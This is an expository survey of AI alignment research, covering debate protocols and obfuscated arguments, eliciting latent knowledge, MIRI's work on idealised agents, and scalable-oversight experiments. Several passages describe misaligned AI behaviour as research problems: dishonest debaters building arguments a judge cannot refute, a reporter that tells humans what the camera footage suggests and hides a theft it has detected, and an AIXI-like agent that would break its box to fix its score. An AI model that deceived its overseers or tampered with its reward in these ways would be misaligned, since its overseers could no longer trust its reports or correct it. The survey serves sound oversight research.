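Later, in *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano thought he had a reasonable candidate solution for a question-answerer, but it was hard to test, hard to adapt to more realistic abilities, and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For a reinforcement learner, he had only a "superficially plausible" solution and little idea whether it would work. The reinforcement learner is the more important case, because he thought a solution for it would imply one under essentially any other reasonable assumptions. All his solutions define good behaviour by what people would say or do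 under suitable conditions, so an AI might recognise that people are making a mistake and still act on that mistake. The alternative is to use the causes of someone's behaviour to infer what they really want. Christiano didn't know how to do that even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited time to think.

Work on the steering problem has produced a precise question and some candidate designs, but no theorem. The question is precise only because the boxes have clean guarantees, and Christiano proposed weakening these gradually to see which ideas still work. By 2018 he had noted on the repost that later posts had superseded most of the original document. Much of that later work is about how to train an aligned system from the beginning rather than how to use finished boxes.

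### Debate between unlimited opponents

A program guided by Hugh's approval is only as good as his ability to judge what it proposes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests a way for him to judge proposals he could not evaluate alone. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The hope is that each will expose the other's errors, so that training them to win also trains them to be honest.

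To find out how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists commonly use polynomial time as a rough definition of feasible computation. They give the debaters unlimited computing power.

A judge working alone can answer only the questions that a feasible computation can answer, a class theorists call P. If one AI may offer evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. One example is whether a timetable exists in which no speaker has two talks at once. If a second AI may argue against the first, the judge can settle harder questions, such as whether some timetable would survive every possible combination of room closures. The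 first AI, Alice, offers a timetable, and the second, Bob, offers the combination most likely to ruin it. The judge checks only that combination. Bob has a winning reply exactly when some combination of closures would ruin Alice's timetable.

With more turns, debate can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets a suitable polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE. This class contains every question a computer could decide with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so took exponential time. The proof uses a standard theorem to turn any PSPACE question into a chain of the form "there is a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a move for Alice…", ending in a check that the judge can do. The debaters take turns making the moves in the chain, and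 the judge does the final check.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half, and her numbers have to add up to seven. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false because there are only two. Bob picks the second half. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, and he picks the last pair. She now has to call 15 or 16 prime. If she says 15, the judge divides it by three and she loses.

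The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Alice and Bob need only a hundred halvings for the numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>, which are far too many to check one by one. If Alice gives the true total, every part of her answer is true, so Bob has nothing to attack.

A judge may need to read even less than this suggests. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must inspect in the question and the debate. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of about a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads twenty bits to learn which operation Bob named, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, and three more for Alice's result and its two inputs. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions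 efficient debate can decide are exactly those a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The number of bits doesn't measure how much time a human judge would need, and Alice still has to write out a million results.

Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies. For real debates, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

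### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could always tell which half contained the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when he can't. Its simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Alice says it has no factors except 1 and itself. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says there are none in either. Bob knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But to pick a range that contains a factor every time, he would have to factor the number.

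In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can locate the flaw. If one step in a million is bad, checking twenty steps at random finds it only 0.002% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could handle this example by learning that factoring is much harder than proving a primality test correct. They still took the problem seriously because dishonest debaters could build such arguments about ordinary physics questions, in ways that looked like honest reasoning. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it isn't. She argues that the claim implies her answer, then does the same for the new claim. After enough rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected many plausible falsehoods that support her answer.

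The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because a correct proof may also need a million steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. In both debates the judge sees one side claiming that every step is sound and the other claiming that some unidentified step is not. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class than PSPACE. For a conclusion in MA, one debater could write out a complete proof that an efficient checker, allowed to toss coins, could verify.

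*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that they may be unable to do this, because an AI can sometimes reach its answer by a short computation of its own even when the version humans can judge is too long for it to produce.

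*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she wins points only if she is right. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something the human can judge directly.

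Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but neither knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version of the final round, Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, she gains 0.1, the amount by which Bob was wrong. If it is false, she loses 0.9. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. She also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

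The difficulty is now on the honest side. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof with ten steps, all necessary, and Bob dishonestly says it has only a 50% chance of being right. He can support this by giving each step a 95% chance of being right and saying that at most one is wrong, so the ten 5% chances of error add up to 50%. His estimate is off by 50 percentage points for the whole proof but by only 5 for each step, so Alice gains little by challenging any one step. If each step has ten necessary parts, he can divide the error further among those parts.

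Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* measures how delicate the argument is. Their example is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. To lower the conclusion's probability to 50%, Bob would have to misstate the chance for at least one study by 12.5 percentage points, and Alice could challenge him on that study. For a proof whose steps are all necessary, *ρ* equals the number of steps.

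Their theorem shows that an honest Alice can secure a minimum expected reward against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every question it raises. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her from profiting by dishonesty on average, using computation that the paper describes as comparable to hers. This second guarantee holds even if her argument is unstable. A dishonest Alice therefore gains nothing from an unstable argument, but an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument loses too. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to distinguish true but unstable arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol rejects both.

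What counts as "comparable" also depends on how many subclaims Alice makes at once. The paper's bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Bob can also draw on all of Alice's abilities, which is reasonable if both are copies of one model but not if Alice is much stronger. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but nobody can run its procedure for constructing him because each step needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him.

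The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance of one subclaim given others. Three new co-authors corrected this in the July 2026 version, which uses the chance of each subclaim taken separately. That version leaves open whether stability is necessary and how often useful arguments have it. One suggestion is to have computers check mathematical proofs, which tend to be delicate, and to keep prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

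### What the AI knows and does not report

Debate only helps with knowledge that an AI can support with an argument humans can follow. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) consider an AI that may know things it can't support this way. The AI guards a diamond in a building full of cameras, locks and other machinery. Part of it, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Humans rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they rate highest.

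Some actions would produce footage that shows the diamond in the vault even though it is gone. To predict the footage well when a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, a predictor must in some sense represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", but they can train it only on cases where humans are sure of the answer.

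Such training could produce at least two reporters. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
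| A thief covers the camera with a picture and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training covers cases like the first two, where the reporters give the same answers and so score equally well. If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

ARC looks for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a world where that method produces a bad reporter. The world must be possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. In most rounds, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network might have a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, while the predictor's might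 record what is at every point in space.

The builder first suggests that a human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose people could think of a hundred software faults, and the operator exploits one while the observers think only of three others. A reporter that copies the observers gives wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons in human concepts but checks for all hundred faults. It does well in training but fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

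The builder then lets AI assistants teach humans new science, so that the labellers know about transistors too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that techniques such as debate make these assistants honest. The breaker answers that training may discover useful patterns far more efficiently than humans or AIs can turn them into science that people understand. The assistants would then cost much more to train than the vault AI, and the method would not meet ARC's requirement that a solution add only a little to the cost.

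If better labels aren't enough, the builder can look for another way to make training prefer the direct translator. Training could penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker responds with a predictor so large and so foreign to human concepts that translating it is even more complex than simulating a human. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for new proposals, describes another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The breaker responds with a reporter that uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers vary, but they still leave out the predictor's knowledge.

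### Reasoning from the worst case

A counterexample in this game shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method could still work on the systems people actually build. In the original vault example, Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter the training process would find. Their argument depends on the possibility that an AI's concepts differ greatly from ours, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe mismatches among the conditions that make the problem hardest. If capable models think mostly in human concepts, many of the rejected methods might work.

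Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for insisting on the worst case anyway. They fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think it may be easier to find a method that always works than one that works in practice, because researchers can test ideas in minutes on imaginary cases instead of waiting for experiments.

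The second reason is more convincing, at least for early research. A single imagined case can rule out a whole family of proposals without anyone having to train a model, as the oversized predictor does for most ways of penalising complexity. But the same rule can exclude useful methods. Installing many cameras that watch one another would make tampering harder, and ARC calls this sensible, but it doesn't count as a solution because a sufficiently capable AI might still defeat it. A developer who has to release a system next year would want to know how capable an AI would have to be to defeat the cameras, and the game doesn't establish this.

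Christiano and colleagues didn't claim to have shown that the problem can't be solved. They could not rule out a combination of training data and penalties on computing time that would favour the direct translator. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress towards a solution or understood why the problem was hard. The 2026 correction to prover-estimator debate doesn't settle whether it can be solved, because Christiano and colleagues' counterexample already assumed that debate works.

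## Theory that assumes unlimited computing power

Theorists of debate often assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power but the judge has only a limited amount. From 2013, MIRI made a similar assumption central to its research.

### Choosing the problems

In a 2015 essay, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, added three filters to the institute's question about what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler. A problem had to be tractable, meaning mathematicians could start on it right away; uncrowded, meaning people working on capability were unlikely to solve it anyway; and critical, meaning nobody could safely leave it to an AI. Designing a reliable reasoner is critical because anyone who delegates it to an AI needs that AI to be reliable already.

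Soares thought only one part of this was controversial, the claim that the question leads to problems worth solving whatever the AI's architecture. His case for it starts with the limits of testing. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits did not use the capacitors that a human designer would need. It used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested their method on a simulated board that left out radio waves, they would have had no warning of this. Soares concluded that developers of a much more powerful search need to understand how it works as well as test it.

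He then divided AI's open problems into those that people could solve with enough computing power and those that they couldn't solve with any amount of it. MIRI worked on the second kind.

### AIXI and the indestructible box

AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically, shows how much people can already do with unlimited computing power. It learns to collect reward in any environment that a computer program could describe. At step *k* it chooses its action *a*ₖ by this rule:

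*a*ₖ = arg max<sub>*a*ₖ</sub> Σ<sub>*e*ₖ</sub> … max<sub>*a*ₘ</sub> Σ<sub>*e*ₘ</sub> (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *w*

*w* = Σ 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup>, summed over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *e*₁…*e*ₘ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k*, *m* | The current step, and the last step the agent plans for |
| *a*ₖ | The action at step *k* |
| *e*ₖ | What the agent receives in return: an observation and a reward, *r*ₖ |
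| *q* | A program that serves as a hypothesis about the world |
| *U* | A universal computer, which runs *q* on the agent's actions and outputs what the agent would receive |
| *ℓ*(*q*) | The length of *q* in bits |
| *w* | The combined weight of all programs that reproduce the past and predict one particular future |
| Σ<sub>*e*</sub>, max<sub>*a*</sub> | Add up over everything the agent might receive; take the best action |
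| arg max | The action that gives the highest total |

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. Suppose only two programs fit everything it has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter gets four times the weight. Under the shorter program, pressing a left-hand button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a right-hand button gives 0. Under the longer program, the left-hand button gives 0 and the right-hand button gives 3. With weights of 4 and 1, the left-hand button scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4 and the right-hand button scores 4 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI presses the left-hand button.

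Even an unlimited ordinary computer could not run AIXI exactly, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. A variant called AIXI-*tl*, which Yudkowsky (2015) describes, considers only hypotheses shorter than *l* bits that a computer can work out within time *t*. It needs only a finite computer, though still an impossibly large one.

Soares used this method to show what brute force can do. In his example, an indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI would become extremely good at answering. It would never have to examine how its hypotheses work, because it only needs each one to predict the score. The box must be indestructible because the program looks for whatever raises the score. If it could break the box, its best plan would very likely be to open it and fix the score at the maximum.

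### The diamond-making machine

In a MIRI thought experiment, a Jupiter-sized computer with internet access and robotic factories has one goal, to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms that are each covalently bound to four others, and the carbon can come from any source. The computer has to build a model of the world from its sensor data, use the model to predict what would happen under each plan, rank those futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the best plan.

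AIXI's way of modelling doesn't help with the ranking. It keeps the programs that reproduce the sensor data, but doesn't specify which part of a program's memory represents a carbon atom. Suppose one program stores a list of atoms and their positions, while another stores the strength of various fields at every point in space, and both predict the same camera footage. A routine that counts carbon atoms in the first program's list won't work on the second, which has no such list. If new evidence rules out the first program, the machine can no longer measure how much diamond it has made.

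Any fixed definition of diamond can fail when the machine learns better physics, because the machine's concept of a covalent bond has to survive the change from a model made of atoms to one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. People manage such changes by starting with mid-scale objects, such as rocks and other people, and adding finer levels as they learn about them. Soares knew of no algorithm that did this, even one too slow to run.

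The programmers could avoid the question by giving a supervisor a button to press whenever the machine seems to be making diamonds, marking the button's signal by hand in the world-model, and having the machine maximise that signal. But this would bring back the box, and this one could be broken. The Alignment Research Center's example of a diamond in a vault raises much the same difficulty for trained systems, where researchers also want to know what a predictor's internal calculations mean in human terms.

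AIXI also sits outside the world it acts on. Only observations, rewards and actions cross the boundary, so AIXI can't represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own hardware. *Unbounded analysis* reports that when other things can cross the boundary too, nobody has a solution, even with unlimited computing power. MIRI later called this group of problems embedded agency.

In the tiling agents problem, an agent has to build a successor that keeps its goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate each possible successor and check what it would do. But an agent has to be larger than whatever it simulates exactly, so every generation would be weaker than the last. MIRI's researchers decided that this solution had assumed away the interesting part of the problem. They then required the agent to approve a successor without predicting its every action, and found that they couldn't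 meet this requirement even for agents with unlimited time to search for proofs. *Unbounded analysis* treats a paper that was too easy to write as a sign that its assumptions have removed the real problem.

### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that someone was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, whereas "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and that the opponent's free choices would upset any fixed mechanism.

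In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It tries every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends, then works backwards from the results. On the machine's turn, a position is winning for the machine if at least one move leads to a winning position, while on the opponent's turn every move must lead to one. The opponent's freedom to choose, which Poe thought made a chess machine impossible, only adds branches to the search. The number of branches is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

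Nobody could run this program, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. One of those ideas, alpha-beta pruning, lets a program skip branches that cannot change its choice. MIRI argues that people who can't say how they would build an aligned AI with a Jupiter-sized computer are in Poe's position, and aren't ready to look for practical shortcuts. Theory can come first, since mathematicians such as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing worked out much of what Poe lacked before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

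The analogy is good evidence that someone can be confused about a problem in a way that no hardware would fix, but weaker evidence that MIRI's research would succeed. Shannon had to supply only the search because chess already had an exact definition of winning, whereas the diamond-making machine's goal has no exact definition. MIRI also chose its examples (Turing, Church, Kolmogorov, Shannon) from people who succeeded, so the list doesn't show how many similar attempts failed.

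Chess also doesn't show that theory has to come before practice. Programmers have to know the steps of a program they write by hand, but they can search for programs automatically without knowing the steps in advance. Soares makes this point himself in *2018 Update* (2018). Evolution produced human intelligence without any model to guide it, and he feared that people could reach AGI in a similar way. He argued that they need the theory to control what they build. Chess provides little evidence about that claim, because Deep Blue reasoned only about a chessboard and its programmers had no reason to worry about its plans for anything else.

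### Pricing statements that nobody has proved

MIRI's best-known mathematical result is about reasoning with too little time to calculate the answer. For example, the definition of π determines its 10<sup>100</sup>th digit, so ordinary probability theory gives a probability of 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. A sensible person who can't calculate the digit would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one in ten. MIRI's researchers call this logical uncertainty, and AIXI has no theory of it because AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computing time.

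In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and treats them as prices in a market. Each day the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement it is considering. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a separate process keeps producing proofs that settle more statements. The traders are all the programs that can compute their trades reasonably quickly. Garrabrant and his colleagues require that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

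This forces sensible prices. For example, if the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.5 for ever more distant digits of π, a trader could sell one share in each statement, receiving 0.5 each time and paying out 1 whenever the digit is a 7. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, she makes 0.4 a share on average and can continue forever. The algorithm must not allow this, so its prices have to approach 0.1, unless some quick program can find a better pattern in the digits.

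The algorithm does this by simulating the traders who bet against it. It gives each trader a budget, combines them into one large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader can't gain, whichever statements turn out to be true. Because trades must change continuously as prices change, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

This was a real advance on a question that had no satisfactory answer, but the algorithm would be far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so we can't tell from them how good its prices will be by any given day. Soares described it as "an interesting hint" about how probabilities can apply to mathematics. He wanted results of this kind, and called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

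MIRI's other results were similar. They included decision theories for agents whose choices other agents can predict, and a proof that certain programs will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlighted two later projects. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames don't take the boundary between agent and world as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. AIXI never has this problem if some program describes its environment.

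### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed this part of MIRI's research. He agreed, for most of MIRI's reasons, that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory. He also agreed that some design mistakes in an advanced AI would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if little other alignment research existed. Taking the other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%.

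Dewey had looked for cases in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, and found none. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Some were impressed by individual papers, but overall the reviews suggested that the research would do little to reduce the danger compared with other technical work. Dewey preferred training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this kind of training would probably work, and that it would leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

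The reviewers' lack of enthusiasm is only moderate evidence, as Dewey knew. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he had the opinion of philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely, and nothing comparable for the rest of the work. He still wanted to fund some of it, because few others would and because a 10% chance of being very useful had some value.

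Soares replied that MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and that MIRI didn't choose problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. This is a good reason to care about foundations, but it gives little reason to expect developers to use MIRI's.

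### Difficulties that unlimited computing power adds

In a discussion below the 2015 essay, the reader jacob_cannell suggested that the assumption makes the problem harder. A program with enormous computing power would tend to predict the far future in full detail, and would then need a way to judge futures too complicated to judge. Soares answered that anyone with too much computing power can choose not to use it. Another reader agreed but said that the assumption could still lead researchers to ask the wrong questions. AIXI looks for one true model of the world, so a researcher who starts from AIXI asks what happens to "diamond" when the true model contains no atoms. A limited system would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision was worth the time. Its designers would have to keep the models connected, a problem that people may have to solve to build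 any capable AI.

That reader had a point about where to look, but the diamond problem remains. A machine with several models can lose track of diamond when it switches between them, just as AIXI can when it replaces its only model.

A stranger difficulty does seem to come mainly from unlimited computing power. Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor like AIXI's could be manipulated by its own hypotheses. It considers every program, including short ones that simulate whole universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that somewhere a predictor weights programs by simplicity and that people act on its predictions. They could then make some easily located part of their universe reproduce the predictor's data exactly, until a false prediction would serve their purposes.

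For this to work, the program for their universe has to compete with the honest explanation, which has to specify our universe and then pick out the predictor's sensor within it. If the honest explanation takes 1,000 bits and their program takes 990, their program gets 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) times the weight. Both have predicted the past perfectly, so past data can't distinguish between them.

No real predictor can simulate a universe until it produces a civilisation, so nobody needs to guard an ordinary AI against this exact failure. A strict enough time limit, as in AIXI-*tl*, would also exclude such programs. A more modest warning still applies to ordinary AI: a hypothesis can fit all the data so far and still contain a process with aims of its own. Finding out whether training ever produces such a process in a neural network requires studying networks.

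### Ideal agents and trained networks

In practice, the more important objection is that the AI people build may not resemble an ideal agent closely enough for the theory to help. Dewey allowed that someone might describe a neural network as a rough approximation to AIXI's method of prediction, but he doubted that the description would explain how the network worked or how it might fail. jacob_cannell compared machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine a few simple principles with many special-purpose approximations and judge the result by trying it.

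Soares answered with an example from AI's past. In the 1970s, programmers built "expert systems" out of logical sentences and improvised rules. They could have said that the world was too messy for anything better, but researchers such as Judea Pearl later worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities, which made many of the improvised rules unnecessary. As jacob_cannell recalled it, Pearl's methods took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and improvised systems dominated most others until trained neural networks replaced them. If he is right, the example supports his position at least as well as it supports Soares's.

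MIRI gave a more radical reply in 2018, when Soares wrote that an AGI built on principles like those of the systems of the time would be too opaque to align, however much people improved its robustness. On that view, the theory was meant to help developers build something other than neural networks. This position is consistent, but it makes the value of the research depend on developers switching to a different approach, and they have kept scaling up neural networks.

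### MIRI's change of course

MIRI tried to supply the alternative itself. In 2017 it moved much of its effort to a largely secret project that used software experiments to look for new foundations for AI, to replace the gradual numerical adjustment that trains neural networks. By the end of 2020 Soares judged that this project had "largely failed", though he didn't know whether to blame its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. His judgment didn't cover the older research on ideal agents, which had continued alongside the project.

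MIRI later judged that the research as a whole was moving too slowly. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented and said that MIRI was better suited to research in the longer run. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that the research "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

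A reader of the January announcement thought this was too gloomy because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. That is a fair point about whether the problem can be solved, but it doesn't help much with MIRI's complaint unless many more people start working on the problem soon.

The team that worked on ideal agents, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that they had parted ways and that the researchers would continue independently, while Abram Demski, one of those who left, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the team a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This insider's opinion is more about the team's influence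 on other researchers than about any effect on the safety of AI systems.

MIRI (2025) describes its current work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. It could probably afford to rebuild the team, since its reserves have roughly tripled, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Work on ideal agents has therefore moved to independent researchers and small groups. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that it was continuing research on infra-Bayesianism and planned to split that work off from its other projects. Debate theorists also still assumed unlimited computing power in a 2026 proof about how little a judge needs to read.

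## Experiments with a built-in capability gap

Proofs about ideal debaters don't show what happens when a real person supervises a real model. Researchers want to find out before AI systems become more capable than everyone who might supervise them, so they create a smaller gap with the people and models they have. They pick a supervisor who is worse than the AI at some task, then compare the supervisor's verdicts with a trusted answer key that the supervisor never sees.

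In the conference example, volunteers who have never organised anything might check the AI's budget after an accountant has worked out which items are wrong. An experimenter can also weaken a supervisor by hiding a document from her, taking away her calculator or replacing her with a small language model. These handicaps are not equivalent, because a supervisor who hasn't read a document lacks information but may still be cleverer than the AI that has read it.

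### People supervising a model that knows more

Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind in 2021. She called them sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts want something done but cannot do it or check it unaided. The AI can do it but may not do it as they intend. The experts can judge the result reliably, and they stay out of the work until the end. The non-experts supervise the AI using the method the researchers want to test. The method works to the extent that the result is as good as it would have been if experts had supervised.

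Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two tests, one of specialist knowledge and one of reading comprehension, while chatting with an unreliable model. They did better than both the model alone and people without it. This was encouraging because the participants had no special method beyond asking questions.

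Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the knowledge questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right than those who sent one or none. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't.

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly in a hypothetical test, including 15 of the 20 whose answers a person knows for certain. If she answers those 20 herself and copies the model on the other 80, she gets 20 + 60 = 80 right. She outscores the model without assessing any of its arguments, and her advantage disappears once the model can answer those 20 questions correctly too.

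Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to the model. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on exactly three of the four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

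Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't raise their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies to several questions, or did both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer.

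In the second study, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about twenty minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

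The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, and again when the researchers offered a later batch of participants $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, since people who expected the model to be right may have counted support for any part of its answer as support for its conclusion. Ten other people, who did the research without AI assistance, scored 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 assisted participants, but two others scored lower than nearly all of the 106.

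Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions would help a non-expert, so better assistance might have worked. But the studies set a reasonable minimum standard. A method isn't providing useful oversight if the supervisor would do just as well by copying the model.

A supervisor may also have trouble explaining what she wants, as the conference organisers did. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to make this easier for people who want a website built but know little about software. Their system takes a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform, and splits it into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or says that she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system uses her answers to revise the remaining questions. At the end, a language model writes a document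 listing what the website must do.

Zhou and colleagues took real websites, had a language model write a list of requirements for each, and treated that list as what the user had wanted. They scored each final document by the proportion of those requirements it met. They compared the tree of questions with ordinary conversation in 37 cases.

| Model that wrote the document | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions | Relative gain |
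|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |
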